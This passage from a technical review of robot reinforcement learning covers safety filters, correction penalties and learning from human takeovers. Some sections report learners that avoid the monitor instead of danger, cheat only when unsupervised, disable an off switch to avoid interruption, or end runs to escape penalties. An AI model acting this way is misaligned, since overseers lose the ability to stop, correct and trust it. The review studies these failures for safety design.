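Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues faced a less extreme version of this problem with their real drone. Their filter's guarantee requires a limit on how far the drone's motion can differ from its model's prediction in one step. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but because the data contained many outliers, they designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, so the guarantee didn't cover some of the errors they had already seen.

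A filter that is wrong enough can be less safe than no filter. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a filter on robots that handle flexible objects. In a transporting task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter, but only 18.2% were safe with a filter trained in advance and then left unchanged. When the filter kept adapting to the policy and the task, 80.2% were safe.

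### Noisy sensors and late measurements

Even with an accurate model, the filter can still fail if it has the wrong distance. Suppose the cart is 0.2 m from the wall, but its sensor reads 0.3 m. The filter then permits 0.6 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s, and the cart hits the wall at 0.28 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step. The filter is stricter than necessary, so it can tolerate an error of about 7 cm here, but not 10 cm.

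The designer could subtract 10 cm from every reading. The cart would then be safe from errors of that size, but with an accurate sensor it could move at only 0.2 m/s. Delays have a similar effect. The humanoid in *FAITH* scans its surroundings ten times a second, so at a walking speed of 1 m/s it would move 10 cm between scans. The researchers did not measure how sensor noise or delay affected safety on the real robot.

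Yang and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to choose safe actions from noisy observations, which makes it less reliant on a filter. This is plausible if the noise in training resembles the noise on the robot. But the robot still needs good measurements without a filter, because it can also walk into an obstacle if the policy gets the obstacle's position wrong.

### Limits that the filter may exceed

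Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their filter's limits in the drone simulations, so about 0.22% of training steps still broke a constraint. At fifty steps a second, that is about one step every nine seconds of flight.

The simulator used to prepare for the real flights added noise and random changes to the drone's behaviour, and violations were more common there. With the filter on, the drone broke constraints in 11.9% of training steps at a correction weight of 0.1, 6.3% at 1 and 2.7% at 10. An unfiltered learner with a violation penalty of 1 broke them in 14.3%. The figures varied widely between training runs, but they suggest that a correction penalty is useful even if the filter stays on, because an imperfect filter then has fewer dangerous actions to stop.

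### Learned filters and their errors

*FAITH* trains its filter without a model of the robot. One network estimates Q(s, a), the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as it can. A value of zero or less means that the robot can stay safe. A second network turns the proposed action a into an executed action u, and training tries to minimise

|u − a|² + λ max(0, Q(s, u) + δ)

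The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions that the first network predicts are dangerous, with a safety margin δ. Even when no action is safe, this filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm if λ is large. An ideal version chooses an action whose predicted harm is within D²/λ of the minimum, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For actions from −1 to 1 and a λ of 100, the predicted harm is at most 0.04 above the minimum.

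This bound applies to predicted harm, so it does not account for errors in the prediction. Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters would apply if both networks were exact, but *FAITH* states that its trained controller has no formal guarantee. Such errors also let some violations through the value-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested on a simulated car.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the filter. On the vehicle task, every run that began in the safe set stayed safe. With half the maximum λ, 99.99% of runs were safe, but with a quarter of it, almost none were. The researchers normally let a separate safety policy control the robot in some training runs so that the first network could learn from that policy's actions. Without those runs, average safety fell to 84%, with large differences between training runs.

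*FAITH*'s full training method kept a simulated walking humanoid out of a protected area in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter. When a push disturbed the robot at the start, the figures fell to 85.5% and 21.5%. The same policies ran on a real humanoid, but the paper gives no failure rates for those demonstrations.

### How often an imperfect filter has to work

A filter error is more likely to cause harm when the policy often proposes dangerous actions. In one of the docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues, the filter intervened about 242 times per run when the policy had been trained without a penalty, and about once per run when it had been trained with a correction penalty.

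If a filter missed one dangerous proposal in a thousand, independently each time, it would miss at least one in about 21% of the first policy's runs but only about 0.1% of the second's. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misjudges a state will probably misjudge it again. A policy that keeps returning to such a state risks an accident from the same error each time.

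## Whether penalties teach a robot to avoid danger or to avoid being stopped

A correction penalty applies only when the filter corrects an action, so a robot can reduce the penalty without becoming safer. Suppose the cart's distance sensor detects brick but not glass, so the filter corrects fast driving near brick walls but not near glass ones. A policy trained with a correction penalty may then favour routes past glass, where the cart can drive fast without losing reward. Something similar happened in Road Runner, where the learner found a corner of the screen that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous.

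A correction penalty can still teach a robot to avoid being stopped rather than to avoid danger, despite the proof that the penalty need not reduce task reward. The proof shows that one of the best-scoring policies never triggers the filter, but that policy can still take dangerous actions if the filter fails to detect them.

### Ending the run to escape penalties

Suppose the cart receives a reward of 0.2 per step for progress but loses 0.36 per step in correction penalties. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, continuing this way has a value of −16, while tipping over has a value of 0 if it ends the run. Proposing only permitted speeds would have a value of 20, but the algorithm may discover tipping over first, and then it collects little further experience of driving.

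If every available policy loses reward, ending the run is the best choice. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence immediately if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if none are. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for bias towards ending runs early, in which a learner can keep moving between two states or enter a third that ends the run. A learner that leaves early does well when the reward for every step is −1 and badly when it is +1.

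Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to train a safety filter that loses reward for violations and for changing commands. A severe violation ends the run, so the filter could avoid further penalties by ending it early. To discourage this, they add a bonus for every step survived and a deduction for ending early.

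For the cart, a bonus of 0.2 per step would raise the value of carrying on from −16 to 4. A deduction of more than 16 for tipping over would also make carrying on the better choice. But with the bonus, a cart that never moved would collect 20 without doing any of its task.

### Standing still and keeping away

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) shows that the range of useful penalties can be narrow. The paper's filter checks whether the robot could carry on for one step and then brake without hitting anything, wherever the obstacles might move. If not, it makes the robot brake. In a simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided triggering the filter above all else, and its performance dropped sharply.

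Thumm and colleagues instead check each proposed movement in full before the robot makes it. If the movement might lead to emergency braking, they replace it with a random safe movement or one that ends near the intended position. This kept interventions rare without reducing performance. However, the policy can still propose unsafe movements, so the method works only while the check stays on.

Penalties for falling can also make a robot stand still. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a legged robot learning from scratch to cross stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of them to avoid a fall. The researchers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed.

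Discounting can encourage a robot to wait even when it will eventually do the task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earns its task reward at the end of the run but incurs penalties throughout, which are larger when it walks. Discounting gives later penalties less weight, so the robot can score better by setting off late. The researchers reward any movement towards the target early in training, then remove this reward so that it doesn't affect the final policy.

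### When being stopped costs reward

A robot can lose reward by being stopped, even if nobody penalises it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to go out and rain was not part of the task.

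Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

An example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5 illustrates the problem. A robot can stay in one state and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to the other and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 2. However, an operator can interrupt the robot in the second state and force it to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives stays where nobody can interrupt it.

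### What different algorithms learn

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any process that changes a robot's actions. They take an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. For the cart at 0.2 m, this function turns every proposal above 0.4 m/s into 0.4 m/s. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests the policy in a simulator before letting the robot act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the policy observes the state when it chooses an action, but not whether something will change that action.

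Q-learning moves its estimate for the executed action towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum includes actions that the supervisor would block. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if every action ran unchanged.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses one particular next action a′ instead of the maximum:

r + γQ(s′, a′)

Virtual Sarsa sets a′ to the action the policy would choose, and it converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa instead uses the action the robot executes, so it takes future blocks into account but still chooses the current action as if nothing could block it. For some problems no policy satisfies both conditions, so Empirical Sarsa cannot converge. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa in its usual form, which uses the executed action, is not safely interruptible, and that using the policy's own choice makes it so.

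Direct policy search doesn't estimate the value of individual actions. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It searches for the policy that earns the most reward given how the supervisor behaves. That policy may be one that deceives the supervisor, though the search can get stuck on one that earns less.

### A supervisor on three squares

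Langlois and Everitt's main test amounts to a row of three squares. The robot starts in the middle and can head for a simulated task on one side or a real task on the other, but ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. Both tasks have a flaw that lets the robot cheat:

| Task | Complete honestly | Cheat | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the robot reaches the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulated one. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor forces the robot to abort.

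Q-learning assigns the real task a value of 3, the reward for cheating without a supervisor. Heading for the real task therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 1.2 for heading for the simulated task. Empirical Sarsa assigns the real task a value of −3 because the supervisor forces an abort there. It assigns −2.6 to heading for the real task and 0.6 to heading for the simulated one.

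The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 of its training runs, with the average reward that follows from those choices.

| Algorithm | Heads for | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated task | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Completes honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

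Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the block, Empirical Sarsa takes it into account, and the evolution strategy exploits how the supervisor decides. Completing both tasks without cheating would earn a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their attempts to cheat reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

Two further tests show a drawback of ignoring changed actions. In the first, the robot crosses a grid where an operator may stop it, unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In the second, the robot passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes 90% of the robot's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while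 the other two avoided it. A real robot trained to ignore interruptions might also fail to avoid damage to its own motors.

### How far this applies to safety filters

The result for Q-learning holds only if the algorithm records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the block becomes part of the environment, and the algorithm learns to avoid it. Storing the proposed action with a penalty worked best in the drone comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, but doing so removes this protection against learning to avoid the supervisor.

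The convergence proofs also require the robot to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong meet this condition by making interruptions occasional at first and gradually more frequent. A reliable safety filter blocks every unsafe action, so the algorithm can't learn what reward that action would have brought.

The proofs cover algorithms that store their estimates in a table. In an additional experiment, REINFORCE, a simple forerunner of PPO, behaved differently from all four other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work, so their results don't predict what PPO will learn on a robot.

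### Human intervention as the only reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, train a robot solely to avoid intervention. A person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly. The step before each takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, with no separate reward for the task. The researchers argue that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid that situation rather than to brake at the last moment.

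The method assumes that the timing of interventions is informative. It models the person as intervening with probability β if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. If β is 0.95, a poor action leads to an intervention 95% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. If β is 0.5, both lead to interventions equally often, so the theory requires a β above 0.5.

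Under this model, the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return by at most

min(gap of the person's judgement, gap of the person's actions) + δε/(1 − γ)

Each gap is how far a policy based on that judgement or those actions falls short, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from them. Someone who judges well but operates the robot clumsily can therefore still train a good policy. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

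The model also requires the person to step in when the robot is merely unhelpful. If the person intervened only to prevent damage, a robot that stood still would never lose reward, so no other policy could score higher.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with cameras, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes, including resets and computing time. It then succeeded in all 20 test trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. It also learned to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open, with a success rate of 95%.

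### When people intervene inconsistently

Luo and colleagues used simulated supervisors to test the effect of badly timed interventions. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, it succeeded in an average of 78% of attempts with informative interventions and 35% with random ones. On a two-legged walking task with a supervisor that walked badly, the average score was 103 with informative interventions and 19 with random ones, on a scale where 100 matches a good reference policy.

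Poor judgement also lowered the score when the interventions were not random. When the walking supervisor acted well but judged the robot's actions badly, the score fell from 109 to 79 and varied greatly between runs. When the supervisor both acted and judged badly, it fell to 34. The real-robot trials didn't vary the quality of the human's judgement, so they don't show how much inconsistency the method tolerates outside simulation.

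People also make systematic errors. *MILE* (2025) models a person who intervenes because they expect the robot to fail, without seeing its next action. Such a person may stop a robot that was about to correct itself.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found a similar problem in simulated driving. Because people react late, a constant cost for each takeover can fall on an action that was already steering the car out of danger. They instead use

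C = 1 − cosine of the angle between the robot's action and the human's

This cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only to the first step of a takeover. It worked better than a constant cost, but it ignores the size of the action, so it wouldn't suit the cart. If the robot proposed moving towards the wall at 1.0 m/s and the human chose 0.4 m/s in the same direction, the cost would be zero.

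### Why some designers still penalise takeovers

If takeovers carry no penalty, a robot can learn to rely on them. Li and colleagues explain that their algorithm's value estimates include the human's good driving after a takeover, so an action that forces a takeover can be rated highly. When the car is near the edge of the road, it may learn to drive off so that the human takes over. In their test without a takeover penalty, the car showed this kind of dependence.

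A small penalty may be enough to prevent it. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to correct the actions of a policy learned from demonstrations. They subtracted 0.05 from the reward for the last step before a human takeover, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in a run counted, so the total penalty was at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Operators took over when they expected failure, damage or a situation from which the robot couldn't recover.

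On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the takeover penalty, the policy reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular human help. The penalty was too small to make giving up worthwhile, which is probably why it didn't produce the excessive caution that Thumm and colleagues found.

### Penalising danger instead of the stop

A designer can penalise the robot for getting too close to danger rather than for being stopped, using a measure such as the predicted distance between the robot and an obstacle after full braking. The penalty then applies even if the filter fails to react. This works best in simulation, where the program knows the position of every obstacle, including those the robot's sensors miss. On a real robot, a penalty that uses the filter's own sensor misses the same obstacles as the filter, so the cart would still favour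 the glass wall. The penalty should also stop once the distance is large enough, or the robot will stay farther from obstacles than it needs to.

*CaT* (2024) penalises legged robots by reducing future reward in proportion to the size of a violation. If the maximum reduction is 50%, a violation half as large as the biggest recent one removes 25% of the robot's reward. This works only if rewards are positive, because cutting a reward of −1 by 25% would raise it to −0.75 and so encourage the violation.

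If no sensor can measure the danger, the designer may have to infer it from when the robot is stopped. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an observer becomes more likely to end the run as unwanted behaviour accumulates, and the algorithm estimates which states the observer objects to. The estimate still depends on the observer noticing the danger.

Penalising stops is less risky if the rule for stopping is accurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) studies a setting where each intervention ends the run with a negative reward. It proves that, in this setting, avoiding interventions never lowers the return and the best policy is safe. The proof can't cover dangers that the rule misses.

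### Leaving human stops unpenalised

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a robot a reward of 10 for completing its task and −0.05 for every other step, with no extra penalty for human takeovers. Leaving out that penalty makes sense if the person intervenes for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour, as in the rain example, or often intervenes by mistake, because a penalty would then discourage good actions.

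The warehouse robot avoided going outside even though nobody penalised the shutdowns, because it lost the reward for the interrupted job. Besides leaving shutdowns unpenalised, the designer needs an algorithm that disregards interruptions, such as Q-learning with executed actions, or another way to exclude the lost reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the data can introduce its own bias.

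If a robot is stopped because it made a mistake, leaving the stop unpenalised discards useful information and may encourage the dependence that Li and colleagues describe. A designer could therefore record why each stop happened, penalise stops caused by dangerous behaviour, and leave routine shutdowns out of the reward.

### Checking behaviour that nobody flagged

Designers can also inspect runs in which neither the filter nor a person intervened. If corrections become rarer and an independent sensor records fewer close calls, the robot has probably become safer. If only corrections become rarer, it may have learned to avoid the monitor.

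Iavorskaia and colleagues' experiments show why counting successes is not enough. In one task, a robot had to insert a lid edge by edge, because pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts. An earlier learning method, tested for comparison, would have scored 100% if every inserted lid counted, but it scored 84% when only edge-by-edge insertions counted. Its successful runs also took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for the researchers' own method, and unexpectedly fast runs are worth checking.

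Such checks work only if the robot behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In Langlois and Everitt's three-square example, the evolution strategy's policy passed every simulated test and cheated in the real task. A designer who trains by direct policy search therefore needs to sample behaviour from real operation, using checks that had no influence on training.

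## What training on physical robots has shown

Most of the physical robots described so far learned in simulation. The humanoid that climbed stairs without a filter, the Crazyflie drones, the humanoids in the CoFiT trials and the quadrupeds that played against a person all ran policies trained beforehand. Those trials show how a trained policy behaves on a robot, but not how many accidents a robot would have while learning one.

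Training in simulation uses far more steps than training on hardware. *λ-Reachability* (2026) trained walking policies in 4,096 simulated environments at once, for at least 1,500 updates of 24 steps each, or at least 147 million steps in total. The policies for its hardware experiments also learned in simulation, with random friction, body mass and pushes to prepare them for a real humanoid. A robot arm described below learned to insert a memory card in 32,000 steps, all on hardware. With so few steps available, researchers who train on hardware depend heavily on demonstrations, human corrections and policies that already work fairly well.

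### Large models that practise with a person watching

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained one to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes with a pair of robot arms. The model first learned from demonstrations, then improved through practice using a method called RECAP.

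In each round, the robots attempt the task and people label every attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A value function, which acts as the critic, learns to predict the return from each moment.

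The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each action labelled "positive" if it led to a result that beat the value function's prediction by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. The policy learns to produce actions that match either label, but on the robot it normally receives the positive one, so it can train on bad actions without imitating them.

RECAP always labels human corrections positive and doesn't penalise the takeover itself, so when the expert repairs a mistake, the only penalty is for the time taken. At 50 steps a second, a 20-second repair lowers the reward by 1,000, but the robot may still avoid the penalty for failure. Li and colleagues found that a simulated car could learn to rely on its driver under similar conditions. RECAP partly guards against this by also collecting attempts without help, in which the same mistake can lead to failure.

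The robots trained on box assembly in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. If no attempt ran past the ten-minute limit, a round took at most 160 hours of robot time. After both rounds, the robots assembled about twice as many boxes per hour. On espresso and the harder laundry task, failures fell by about half. An espresso attempt failed if the robot dropped the coffee holder or spilled coffee, but the success rates don't separate these accidents from timeouts.

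One RECAP experiment trained a robot, without corrections, to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Penalties for failure can therefore remove a specific mistake on a real robot, at least when the worst result is a badly folded shirt.

### When the correction is itself a mistake

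Labelling every correction as positive makes sense only if people correct robots well. This is doubtful for humanoids, because the operator has to control the whole body and both hands. *ROVE* (2026) reports that interventions after a humanoid has nearly failed are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. Its method learns a value function from experience of mixed quality and uses it to improve the policy, so the robot doesn't simply copy the operator. On real manipulation tasks, it outperformed other methods that learn from experience.

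*BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a human would correct a proposed action and how much that correction would vary. Because a person can be consistent in one direction and not in another, the constraint on the policy weights each part of the action by the inverse of its predicted variance. If people inserting a plug correct its height to within 1 mm but their sideways corrections vary by 4 mm, an error in height counts 16 times as much as an equal sideways error. A correction penalty based on ordinary squared distance would count both the same.

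With equal amounts of new data, *BEE* succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three of its physical-robot tasks. Fewer interventions mean less work for the operator but not necessarily fewer accidents, because people also step in when a robot is merely stuck.

A person also can't easily hold up a humanoid for hours while it learns to walk. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) gives this job to a second robot, which also guides the learner, detects failures and resets it for the next attempt. The second robot protects the learner's body without judging each of its commands. But it can't carry a full-sized humanoid, and people still have to design the training programme for each task.

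### A safety driver and a surgical robot

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The reward was the car's forward speed. A run ended when the car exceeded 10 km/h, or when a safety driver took over because the car had left its lane and could not recover. The only penalty was the loss of future reward, which, with a discount factor of 0.9, was worth at most ten steps of driving at a steady speed.

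The best version trained for 15 minutes over 11 runs, covering 195.5 metres in total, less than the length of the road. It then drove the whole road without the driver taking over. A version that learned from the camera's pixels needed 37 minutes and 35 runs, and the driver still had to take over once in the test. These are the best results for each version, so they don't show how reliably the training works.

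Sometimes the driver took over because someone else needed the road. Kendall and colleagues then used an "undo" command, which discarded the run and restored the earlier policy, so the car wasn't penalised for a stop it hadn't caused. They also point out that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, which leaves it with less to learn from.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a learned filter instead of a person in *Recovery RL*. Their surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, has expensive and delicate arms. Using images from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles.

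The researchers first guided the arm into obstacles on purpose, collecting 6,000 steps of data, of which 649 contained violations. From these, a safety critic learned to estimate

Q_risk = E[c₀ + 0.55c₁ + 0.55²c₂ + …]

where c is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. If a proposed action had an estimate above 0.05, a separate recovery policy chose the action instead. With an exact critic, a certain collision five steps ahead would score 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, so the filter would react. It would ignore one six steps ahead.

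After blocking an action, the algorithm trained the task policy on the proposed action and the safety critic on the action executed instead. It did not subtract a penalty from the reward. In a simulated task, the robot rarely succeeded when the algorithm trained both on the executed action.

On the real arm, the researchers compared this method with an unprotected learner and with one penalised through a Lagrange multiplier, training each three times. The comparison with the penalised learner is unusually direct because both methods used the same pretrained safety critic, one to block actions and the other to penalise them. Blocking led to more successes and fewer collisions. Its ratio of successes to collisions, with 1 added to each count, was about three times that of the next best method.

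Every collision that remained under *Recovery RL* happened while the recovery policy was inactive, because the critic had not detected the danger. Detecting danger more accurately from the camera images would therefore have helped this robot more than a better recovery manoeuvre. In several of the simulated tasks, by contrast, most violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over.

### One near-miss from proposal to changed behaviour

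*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a near-miss enters the training data. The paper is from a Google team, not the team that developed CBF-RL. The robot was a Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg quadruped, and one of its tasks was to walk using less energy.

The policy proposed changes to the gait, such as how often the robot stepped and how long each foot stayed in the air. Another controller turned these into motor torques. A filter checked the robot's height, tilt and movement. If any of them left its permitted range, for example if the body tilted more than about 15 degrees or moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, a recovery controller took over for one second.

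Suppose the policy proposes a gait that makes the robot lean. The filter checks the robot's state, not the proposed command, so the command reaches the motors. A few steps later the body tilts past 15 degrees and the recovery controller steadies it, which makes this a close call rather than a blocked command.

While the recovery controller is in charge, the policy keeps making proposals, which the robot doesn't carry out. For each of these steps the algorithm stores

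(state, proposed action, reward − 1)

A one-second takeover lasts dozens of steps, so the total penalty is much larger than 1. The penalty doesn't help the policy choose between its proposals during that second, because none of them has any effect. The proposal that caused the lean isn't penalised at its own step, but the policy learns to avoid it because the return from that step includes the later penalties.

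At the start of training on the energy task, the recovery controller controlled the robot for about 20% of steps, but by the end it was hardly ever needed. The robot never fell in 45 minutes of training, and its final gait used 34% less energy than its standard trot. Because the filter reacted to the robot's measured tilt and speed, the policy almost certainly had to become steadier to avoid the penalty. The paper doesn't report how the trained policy performs with the recovery controller turned off.

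The robot also learned to walk with its feet close together, with no falls in 29 minutes. Balancing on two legs was harder. Although the policy had already trained in simulation, the robot fell a few times (fewer than five) in 28 minutes, and the recovery controller's share of steps dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

Simulation was a poor guide to which recovery controller to use. The researchers tried a neural network trained in simulation and a conventional controller tuned in simulation, and the conventional one worked better on the robot. They also had to adjust the filter's limits on the real A1 while it took random actions.

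### Assembly tasks with corrections on hand

Some of the RLIF researchers later built a system called HIL-SERL. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train robot arms to install computer parts, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Each of the twelve policies took one to six hours to train, including resets and computing. Together they took just under 24 hours.

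A person watched and took over when the robot was stuck or heading for a state it couldn't recover from. The robot earned a reward only for completing the task, as judged by an image classifier. Takeovers carried no penalty, but on grasping tasks the robot lost a little reward each time it operated its gripper.

The algorithm stored the person's actions in both an ordinary replay buffer and a demonstration buffer, and drew half of each training batch from each buffer. The memory-card task began with 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps each, or at most 2,000 steps in total. If corrections doubled that to 4,000 while the ordinary buffer grew to 32,000, each step in the demonstration buffer would be drawn eight times as often as each step in the ordinary one. The demonstration buffer therefore works rather like the danger buffers described earlier, except that it keeps examples of what to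 do instead of examples of failure.

Each of the twelve policies succeeded in all 100 trials with nobody intervening. For each task, that is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Policies that learned only by imitating people succeeded about half the time on average. In a further test on three tasks, the researchers withheld corrections but supplied 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% for inserting the memory card and to zero for fitting a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

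These policies did not depend on the person as the filter-only navigation policy depended on its filter. One likely reason is that the training data included the person's actions, so the policy could learn what to do instead of the action it had proposed. The person also helped less and less as the policy improved. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success, because the critic then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

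The intervention rate fell to zero during training, but it is not an independent measure of safety, because the operators decided when to step in and deliberately helped less as the policy improved. The researchers report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer started up.

People can't correct a robot live during every task. When one robot had to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers considered live corrections impractical and gave it 30 demonstrations instead.

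Later work has mostly tried to make better use of corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, and measures unaided success, human intervention and efficiency, but not collisions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and similar methods for not explicitly considering visual robustness. Visual robustness also matters for safety, because a change in lighting could affect both the policy and the classifier that rewards it.

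### Building the limits into the action

Another method, called ATACOM, changes what the policy's output means so that no output can violate a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) explains that the method adds an extra variable to each constraint, which turns an inequality into an equation. The solutions form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the policy's output determines only the movement along it.

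For the cart, the constraint is that its distance d from the wall must not fall below zero. With an extra variable μ, this can become

d = μ²/2

which has no solution for a negative d. On a graph of d against μ, the solutions form a curve whose direction at any point is (μ, 1). If the policy chooses a speed a along the curve, the cart's speed relative to the wall is

v = aμ/√(1 + μ²)

At 0.2 m from the wall, μ is about 0.63, so an output of 1 gives a speed of 0.53 m/s. The same output gives 0.30 m/s at 0.05 m and zero at the wall. Different outputs always produce different speeds until the cart reaches the wall, so there is no action aliasing before then. A computer applies the rule in short steps, which can carry the robot slightly off the curve, and a correction term pulls it back.

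*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that disturbances cause only limited constraint violations, and reports that a robot learned to play air hockey safely in a real-world experiment. Someone still has to write down the constraints. In a 2026 extension, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, these include joint limits, boundaries around the table and minimum heights for parts of the arm. The extension was evaluated on three tasks, all in simulation.

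### The protection underneath

A learning robot usually has several simpler forms of protection, whatever algorithm it uses. Motor drives limit torque and speed. Software can keep the arm inside a fixed workspace, compliant control makes it yield when it touches something, and an emergency stop halts it if the other protections fail. These are safety filters too, although most enforce a fixed limit without predicting what will happen next.

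HIL-SERL's contact tasks used an impedance controller, which pulls the robot's hand towards a target position as if by a spring and limits how far ahead of the hand the target can be. If the spring had a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit were 1 cm, the spring could pull with at most 10 newtons. A policy output that set the target 3 cm ahead would then have the same effect as one that set it 5 cm ahead. This is another example of action aliasing, although researchers seldom describe this part of the system as a filter.

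Hardware studies tend to report what people and recovery policies did, but not what these lower layers did.

| Study | Protection during training | What the results record |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Safety driver, emergency stop, run ends above 10 km/h | Number of runs, but not why each one ended |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Learned filter and recovery policy | Collisions, and whether recovery was active at the time |
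| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Recovery controller | Falls, and share of steps under the recovery controller |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Human takeovers, limited impedance controller | Share of steps under human control, but not how often the controller limited a command |
| Amin and colleagues | Expert takeovers | Number of attempts with takeovers |

A fall in the number of takeovers is hard to interpret without figures for the lower layers. The policy may have learned to press gently, or it may still press just as hard while the controller limits the force. These two policies would behave very differently on a robot with a stiffer controller.

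### Comparisons missing from the hardware record

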